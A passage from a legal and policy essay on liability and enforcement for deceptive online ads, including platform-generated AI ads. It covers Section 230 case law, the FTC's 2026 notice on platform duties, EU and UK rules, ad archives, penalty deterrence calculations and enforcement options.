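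Platforms have usually won cases about scam ads. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a woman sued Google over ads for mobile phone services that charged people without proper consent. She argued that Google had contributed to the fraud because its keyword tool suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone". The judge dismissed the case, considering the tool neutral because advertisers could ignore the suggestion or use it honestly.

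Two rulings from June 2024 are less favourable to platforms. In *Calise v. Meta*, Facebook users sued over fraudulent ads that they said had cheated them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 barred claims such as negligence but not claims for breach of contract, because the contract claims rested on Meta's own promise, in its terms of service, to act against harmful conduct. In *Forrest v. Meta*, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness. A federal trial judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, partly because Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising software had helped determine what the finished ads looked like. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegation was true, so the ruling only allows the case to proceed.

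### When the platform writes the ad

Forrest's argument matters much more now that platforms generate scripts, pictures and presenters. Immunity probably depends on where the false part of the ad came from:

| What the platform does | Whether the ad is still someone else's content |
|---|---|
| Carries the affiliate's finished video | Yes |
| Chooses who sees the video and shows it more often where it works | Yes in most appeals courts, though one has ruled otherwise on recommendations |
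| Writes ten headlines, of which the affiliate picks a false one | Disputed |
| Generates an ad from a product page and repeats a false claim on that page | Disputed, but the platform has a good argument |
| Generates an ad and adds a false claim that the seller never made | Probably not |

Platforms would argue that the seller starts the process, supplies the product information and accepts the result, so the generator is a neutral tool like Google's keyword suggestions. Courts have also protected automatic editing, such as the extracts search engines show from web pages. But a search extract repeats words already on the page. If the seller said only that a cream moisturises, and the platform's model writes that it cured a woman's eczema, no other person provided that information.

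Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover what generative AI writes. Their view doesn't bind courts, which interpret the text that Congress passed. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), saying that an AI that writes poems or polemics does more than choose among other people's content. The Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

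Even if a platform lost immunity, the FTC would still have to prove that the platform itself engaged in a deceptive or unfair practice, and the platform would reply that viewers see the ad as the brand's message. The FTC's best route would be to argue that the platform supplied deceptive marketing material. The FTC said this ground did not fit Rytr's case because customers had used the tool. A platform that invents the eczema claim, pairs it with a synthetic patient and shows the result to people with eczema has done more than Rytr did. Companies' terms often make the advertiser responsible for generated content. These terms can determine who pays whom afterwards, but they don't bind the FTC or a deceived buyer.

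### What Meta earned from scam ads

The argument about platforms became more pressing in November 2025, when Reuters published figures from internal Meta documents. Late in 2024, Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, roughly $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, its users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta's software banned an advertiser only when it calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and Meta charged suspected scammers below that threshold higher prices. Because Meta personalises ads, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them.

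Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture, that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, and that the higher prices were meant to deter fraud. The estimate covers scams whether or not they use AI, so it doesn't measure revenue from synthetic ads.

The 95% threshold matters more for the law than the total does. If the software's estimates are accurate, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds are frauds, and all 1,000 can go on advertising at a higher price. That would be damaging evidence under a test of what a company knew or had reason to know. Meta could say that a lower threshold would ban honest small businesses, and a 90% threshold would ban about 100 of them in this example, but a platform can investigate an account without banning it.

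### The September 2026 notice

On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it might update its impersonation rule to address the platforms' role. The current rule targets the scammers themselves, as the American consumer group Truth in Advertising explains in *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*. In an advance notice published in the Federal Register on 1 October (document 2026-20143), the FTC asks whether search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces should have duties of their own. An advance notice requests views before any rule is drafted, and the comment period ended on 30 November.

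The FTC's concern is optimisation software, which finds the people most likely to respond to an ad. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency said that platforms profit from it "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's complaint that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

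Truth in Advertising supports new duties and cites its Google searches for "passport application" and "passport renewal". Both times, the top sponsored result was an ad for Gov+, a private company, and the State Department's own paid ad appeared further down. Google's policy is to label such private services "Not a government website", but the Gov+ ad had no such label. The group also found that 120 of the 141 active passport couriers registered with the State Department used deceptive marketing. The Google example shows that a platform can apply a sensible policy badly. Neither finding shows that optimisation made the problem worse, which the FTC would need to establish for a rule about optimisation.

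The notice relies on a narrow reading of Section 230. TechFreedom's *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* says that the FTC treats the immunity as covering only passive hosting, so a platform would lose it by curating, recommending or promoting other people's content. The agency draws on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the plaintiff's daughter had died after TikTok showed her a video of a choking challenge. A federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. It cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court had recognised that platforms express themselves when they select content, and reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's speech under the First Amendment, they are not somebody else's information under Section 230.

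TechFreedom replies that publishers have always chosen and promoted other people's writing, so a law that protects platforms as publishers must cover that choice. It also notes that the statute's definitions mention picking, filtering and organising content, and that every other appeals court to decide the point has disagreed with *Anderson*. TechFreedom's is the stronger reading of the text. But its prediction that platforms could not survive lawsuits over every recommendation goes too far for a rule limited to paid ads. A platform can check an advertiser before taking its money far more easily than it can check billions of free posts. Courts would ultimately decide, because since 2024 they no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

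The notice is compatible with the FTC's decision to release Rytr. Rytr sold a subscription and, according to the Commission, did not know how customers used the text. A platform delivers the ad, earns money when people respond and receives their complaints. The same knowledge test could therefore make a platform liable but not a tool maker.

Even a strong rule would not apply to most of this chain, because the existing rule concerns people who impersonate governments and businesses. It would help against a generated video that pretends to come from a well-known pharmacy. But the generated woman with the cleared-up eczema depicts no real person and claims to represent only the brand selling the cream, so a platform could check every advertiser for impersonation and still run her ad.

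### Platform duties in Europe and Britain

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that hosts other people's content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. American platforms can usually keep their immunity after a complaint, but a European platform that ignores a precise and well-founded notice about the face-cream ad risks losing its protection. It does not have to search all its content for illegal ads, because the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

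The European exemption also applies differently to optimised and generated ads. It covers neutral hosts. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace takes an active role if it helps sellers optimise the presentation of their offers or promotes those offers, and that it cannot rely on the exemption if that role gives it knowledge of the offers or control over them. A platform that writes the script and generates the presenter seems to have at least as much control as eBay did. Its strongest reply would be that its software runs automatically, so it has no actual knowledge of any particular ad.

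The Act places further duties on platforms whether or not an ad is illegal. They must label each ad as an ad and show who paid for it and the main reasons the viewer is seeing it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the serious risks that their systems create, including their advertising systems. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This approach suits scam ads well, because the Commission can challenge a policy such as a 95% threshold for banning fraudsters without proving who deceived which buyer.

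A platform's duties can be heavier when an ad uses a real person's data. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, which runs a Romanian marketplace site where someone had posted a false ad presenting a woman as a sex worker, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court held that Russmedia was responsible under EU privacy law, that it had to check before publication whether an advertiser posting sensitive data is the person concerned or has that person's consent, and that the hosting exemption did not excuse it. Someone whose digital replica appears in an ad about an illness might rely on this ruling, but it would not cover a synthetic performer, who has no personal data.

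The United Kingdom has chosen to give platforms specific duties under its Online Safety Act, and the regulator Ofcom is drafting a code on fraudulent advertising. Ofcom's *Volume 1 Context* proposes that platforms assess the signs of fraud in their own advertising business. Ofcom's *Volume 3 Ensuring Account Integrity* would have them verify that account holders work for the person or organisation they advertise, stop banned advertisers from returning and restrict accounts that show signs of fraud. These checks would hinder anonymous affiliates who keep opening new accounts. An established face-cream company with a verified account would pass them all, so someone would still have to notice if it made a false claim about eczema.

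## Finding, proving and penalising violations at scale

A regulator can act against the face-cream company only after somebody notices the false claim about eczema and keeps a copy of the ad. The company is likely to be deterred only if it expects to lose more than the claim earns.

### How regulators hear about an ad

Many FTC investigations start with complaints. The agency handled about 3.7 million inquiries and reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. But a buyer whose eczema cream doesn't work may just decide that it doesn't suit her skin, and by then she probably can't find the ad again.

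The campaign of 200,000 variants, each seen by 50 people, left 200,000 viewers with a false belief. If one in 1,000 of those viewers complains, the FTC gets 200 complaints, nearly all about different ads. Staff can sort complaints by company, so a large campaign under one name might still stand out, but an affiliate who sells the cream through twenty shop names would be much harder to spot.

Competitors have more reason to complain, and they brought about three-quarters of the matters that NAD closed in 2025. But they can only complain about ads they know about. Humann could sue over hundreds of TikTok videos because anyone could watch them. A rival of the face-cream company has little chance of seeing a video that reaches only 50 people.

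An investigator can also look for the ads herself. Her own feed shows only the ads the software selects for her, so she might set up test accounts that search for eczema treatments. Twenty such accounts, each shown ten of the campaign's ads, would turn up at most 200 of the 200,000 variants.

Searching a platform's public ad archive is usually quicker, but the platform controls what the search returns. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta learned that Japanese regulators were using its Ad Library to test how well it tackled scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the suspicious ads. This removed some real scams, but it also made the search results look cleaner than the rest of the platform. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that Japan did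 not impose the advertiser-verification rules it had been considering, and that Meta then used the method elsewhere. A Meta spokesperson said the removals were genuine enforcement.

### What the ad archives keep

In the United States, Meta's archive shows an ordinary commercial ad only while it is running, so a regulator can't find the ad there once it stops. Meta's *Ad Library Tools* explains that the company keeps ads about politics and social issues for seven years, and ads shown in the EU for a year after anyone last saw them. NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, a Brazilian comparison of platforms, reports similar coverage for Britain but not for Brazil. Most other platforms' archives go back about a year for commercial ads, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. When Meta catches a scam, it often deletes the whole page along with its ads, as Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game*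 points out, so scam ads can disappear from the public record sooner than others.

Meta may still hold copies internally, and the FTC can demand them, but only once it knows whose ads to ask for.

In the EU, Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep each ad in a searchable public archive until a year after it last ran. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the platforms comply. They used a browser extension that records the ads its users see and the platform's explanation of why each user saw them. They then checked whether a sample of ads shown in Germany between September 2024 and March 2025 appeared in the archives.

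| Archive | What it discloses about targeting | Sampled ads matched to an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, gender and location | 181 of 351 on Facebook, 399 of 438 on Instagram |
| Google | Five broad categories, without details | 189 from YouTube |
| X | Detailed terms, without saying what kind of targeting each represents | 1,458 |

The YouTube figure is low partly because no identifier links an ad to its archive entry, so it doesn't show that the other ads are missing. The Facebook figure is more troubling, because the researchers could not find 48% of the ads even with their identification numbers. Removals may explain some of the missing ads. Under Article 39, when a platform takes an ad down as illegal or against its terms, the archive must leave out the ad's content and the advertiser's name and give the reasons for removal instead.

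The European archives also give little information about targeting. An official could not tell from Meta's three categories that the software showed "Calm skin at last" to people who had searched for eczema treatments, which is what makes the phrase misleading. Google's entries can even attribute targeting to the wrong party. When the researchers ran their own YouTube ad, they chose only a location (France) and let Google find the audience, but the archive listed demographic and contextual targeting as well and attributed all of it to them.

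### Orders and refunds

If the FTC wins, it gets an order forbidding the company to repeat the practice. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency obtained 49 permanent injunctions and court orders awarding more than $1.8 billion, and 14 judgments imposing more than $1 billion in civil penalties. Most of this money came from one settlement with Amazon over Prime subscriptions, which included $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty.

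Refunds became harder for the FTC to get in 2021. For decades the agency had asked federal courts to make deceptive companies repay customers under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to grant a "permanent injunction". The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) calls this the agency's primary way of getting money for first-time violations. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Scott Tucker, who ran payday-loan companies and had challenged an award of $1.27 billion. As Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) summarises the opinion, an injunction prevents future conduct and doesn't compensate for past conduct. Congress had also enacted section 19, a separate refund provision whose conditions would be pointless if the agency could avoid them through section 13(b).

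Suppose an announcer in the face-cream ad says "Eczema gone in a week". To get refunds without a settlement, the FTC must now obtain a final order through its own administrative process, then show a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This can take years, during which the company can spend the money. But if an invented customer makes the same claim, the ad breaks the Consumer Review Rule, and section 19 lets the FTC go straight to court for refunds. *AMG* does not bind state attorneys general when they sue under their own laws.

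### When a deceptive ad carries a penalty

Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* notes that the FTC normally can't get civil penalties from an advertiser just for running a deceptive ad. The company must have broken an FTC rule or order, or have known that the FTC had already condemned the practice in an earlier litigated case. To establish that knowledge, the agency sends companies notices describing such cases. In October 2021, it sent notices about endorsements to more than 700 companies.

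A first offender therefore faces no federal penalty for the announcer's false claim, but could face one of up to $53,088 for the invented customer's. The eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, still listed that amount in July 2026 under *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The amount normally rises with inflation every January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) explains that the calculation depends on the October price index, which was not published because of the government shutdown in autumn 2025. New York's law on synthetic performers sets much lower penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

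### How likely a penalty has to be

Suppose a misleading variant earns $20 more than an honest one would. An advertiser who cares only about money will stop running it if the expected penalty exceeds that gain. If $G$ is the gain, $F$ the penalty and $p$ the chance of having to pay it, the condition is

$$pF > G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{F}.$$

At New York's maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the chance of a penalty must exceed 20/5,000, or 0.4%. At the FTC's maximum of $53,088, it must exceed about 0.04%. Both thresholds are low, but they assume that every variant is a separate violation and that the court imposes the maximum.

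The table below shows how a court's method of counting violations would affect a campaign of 4,000 such variants. Each variant gets 50 views, and the campaign runs for 30 days and earns an extra $80,000.

| What counts as one violation | Chance needed at $5,000 | Chance needed at $53,088 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |
| Each day | 53% | 5% |
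| Each variant | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Each view | 0.008% | 0.0008% |

New York's statute doesn't specify which of these is right. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains that each breach of an FTC order is a separate offence, and that a continuing failure to obey counts as a new offence each day. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million mailings as a separate violation of an FTC order, but the total penalty was $1.75 million, about ten cents a mailing. Under the FTC Act, courts must consider the company's culpability, record and ability to pay, so a judge is unlikely to multiply $53,088 by 200,000 views. A fine based on turnover avoids the counting problem. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

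The result also depends on whether finding one variant exposes the others. Suppose each of the 4,000 has a one in 100,000 chance of coming to a regulator's attention, independently of the rest. If the regulator can prove only the variant it found, the expected penalty at $5,000 is five cents a variant, and deception pays easily. If it can get records of the whole campaign, the chance that matters is the chance of finding at least one:

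$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{4000} \approx 3.9\%.$$

The penalty would then be nearly $20 million and the expected cost about $780,000, almost ten times the campaign's gain. In this example, good records deter the company more than any plausible increase in the penalty would.

No penalty deters a seller who can't pay it. If $A$ is the money a court could actually reach, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{G}{\min(F, A)}.$$

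A larger fine won't deter a seller who makes $80,000, moves most of it abroad and leaves $10,000 in an American account. The toy maker Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. The agency also suspended part of a $25 million judgment against Ascend Ecom, which sold online business opportunities. The FTC can ban such people from an industry, as it did Ascend Ecom's owners, or refer them to prosecutors. About 25 defendants in cases connected to its work were sentenced in the 2025 fiscal year, and those sent to prison received an average of 38 months. The FTC can also pursue companies that helped a seller and can afford to pay, such as the payment processor Paddle, which paid $5 million.

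### The FTC's staff and priorities

The chance of a penalty depends on how many cases enforcers can bring. Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million and 1,100 full-time posts for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). The agency has asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts for 2027, 583 of them in consumer protection. Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, so much of it may not go to policing ads.

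In the 2025 fiscal year the FTC filed 40 complaints in federal court and issued nine administrative ones, covering every kind of consumer-protection violation. If 1% of the 8 million advertisers that use Meta's generative tools showed an invented customer, the FTC would have to penalise about 30 of those 80,000 advertisers a year to reach the 0.04% threshold, equal to three-fifths of the new cases it filed that year. None of the AI cases it lists among the year's achievements concerned a synthetic ad.

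Mufarrige (2026) said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, delivered in March, that the agency was concentrating on "pocketbook issues", and discussed price transparency, privacy (particularly children's) and AI innovation. He described cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, and defended setting aside the Rytr order. The budget request adds other priorities, including health claims about treatments for gender dysphoria in children and what the agency calls censorship by technology companies.

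Fake reviews are the enforcement priority closest to synthetic advertising. Benesch's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the December 2025 warning letters as the FTC's first public use of the Consumer Review Rule and a sign of tougher enforcement. Newsroom America reports that in October 2026 the agency sued Digital Forensics Corporation, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, over allegations that included deceptive reviews.

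Congress may give the FTC more to do. *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (Bracken, 2026) reports that a House subcommittee approved a bill on 1 September to create an FTC-led task force on scams. Its Republican co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said Americans had reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025 and that no single agency could see the whole picture. At the same meeting Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, warned that the Trump administration had "systematically undermined" the FTC. The president had fired its two Democratic commissioners, with the Supreme Court's approval. The FTC returned nearly $318 million to consumers in fiscal 2025, about 2% of the losses Houchin cited, although much of the refunded money came from older cases.

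### Keeping every variant

One proposal is to make advertisers or platforms keep each variant of an ad, with its dates, its number of views and the characteristics the software used to choose its audience. Investigators could then start from one complaint, draw a proper sample and prove violations across a whole campaign. Storing 200,000 short videos of five megabytes each takes one terabyte, which costs about $25 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The FTC already requires telemarketers to keep each unique recorded message, along with details of their calls, for five years.

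Privacy is a more serious problem than cost. A list of who saw the memorial-ring ad is a list of bereaved people, which would be valuable to hackers and data brokers. Platforms could keep counts for groups instead of names, but that gives little protection when only one person saw a variant. It would be safer to leave the records with the platform, limit how long it keeps them and require a formal demand before an investigator can see them. Platforms also have to share the duty, because advertisers often don't know which variants the software ran or why.

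### Opening archives to researchers

Outside researchers cost the regulator almost nothing and can find patterns that can't be seen in any single complaint, as Papadogiannakis and colleagues did with disguised ads on news sites. For researchers to do this in the United States, platforms would have to keep commercial ads after they stop running and allow bulk searches. Advertisers would object that rivals could copy their best ideas, though rivals can already see the ads while they run.

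A better objection is that a public archive may give false reassurance. The European archives are incomplete despite the law, and Meta's response to the Japanese searches shows that a platform has a reason to clean up whatever inspectors look at. The browser extension in Benzaamia and colleagues' study can be used to check an archive because it separately records the ads people see. A regulator could pay a few thousand volunteers to run a similar extension and fine a platform when too many of the ads they saw were missing from its archive. The volunteers would also give up some privacy, but they would have agreed to do so.

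### Asking buyers what they understood

Willis's proposal to survey a company's customers instead of testing its ads would be cheap. At $40,000 a survey, the FTC could study 25 companies for $1 million, about a quarter of one percent of its present budget.

To show that the company caused a false belief, the agency would also need to compare the company's customers with buyers of similar creams, and it would probably need some of the ads. Making advertisers run the tests would save public money, but they would have an incentive to ask vague questions because a bad result would become evidence against them, so the regulator would have to write or at least approve the questions.

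### Screening ads with AI

Language models can read ads far faster than people can, and Britain's ASA already uses them to do so. By its own account, its system processed about 28 million ads in 2024. American regulators could copy commercial ads from Meta's archive every day, which would partly make up for the ads' later disappearance.

Most of the ads such a system flags may be honest. Suppose 1% of 200,000 ads are deceptive, and the software catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 1,800 deceptive ads and 9,900 honest ones, so people must check the results. At three minutes each, that takes about 585 hours, or 15 weeks of work for one person, which is worthwhile to find 1,800 violations. The software should look for false claims rather than signs of AI, because detectors of AI content can be unreliable. The FTC took action against Workado, which claimed its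 detector for AI-written text was 98% accurate, when independent testing found 53%.

Sellers can use the same kind of software that regulators use to check ads. A company that generates 10,000 scripts can run them through its own checker and publish only those that pass, so the regulator's system would gradually face ads selected to get past it. Regulators can keep their methods secret, change them often, and have people review a random sample of the ads that passed. A phrase like "Calm skin at last" will still pass unless the system also has data on who saw it.

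### Letting buyers sue

Private suits don't depend on the FTC's budget or priorities. Congress could let consumers enforce the Consumer Review Rule, and states could give them fixed damages, since few people will sue over an $18 cream. New York already lets someone injured by false advertising recover $500 if her actual loss is smaller. In a federal class action, 10,000 buyers who spent $180,000 in total could claim $5 million, a risk any solvent company would take seriously.

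It would also put pressure on honest companies, which may pay to settle a weak claim over the size of a label because defending it costs more. To sue together, buyers must usually show that the important questions have the same answer for all of them, and the company will reply that each person saw a different ad. A buyer may also be unable to prove which ad she saw. A duty to keep every variant of an ad would help with both problems, because her lawyer could show that the same eczema claim appeared in thousands of them. But lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have no reason to sue a seller with $10,000 in the bank.
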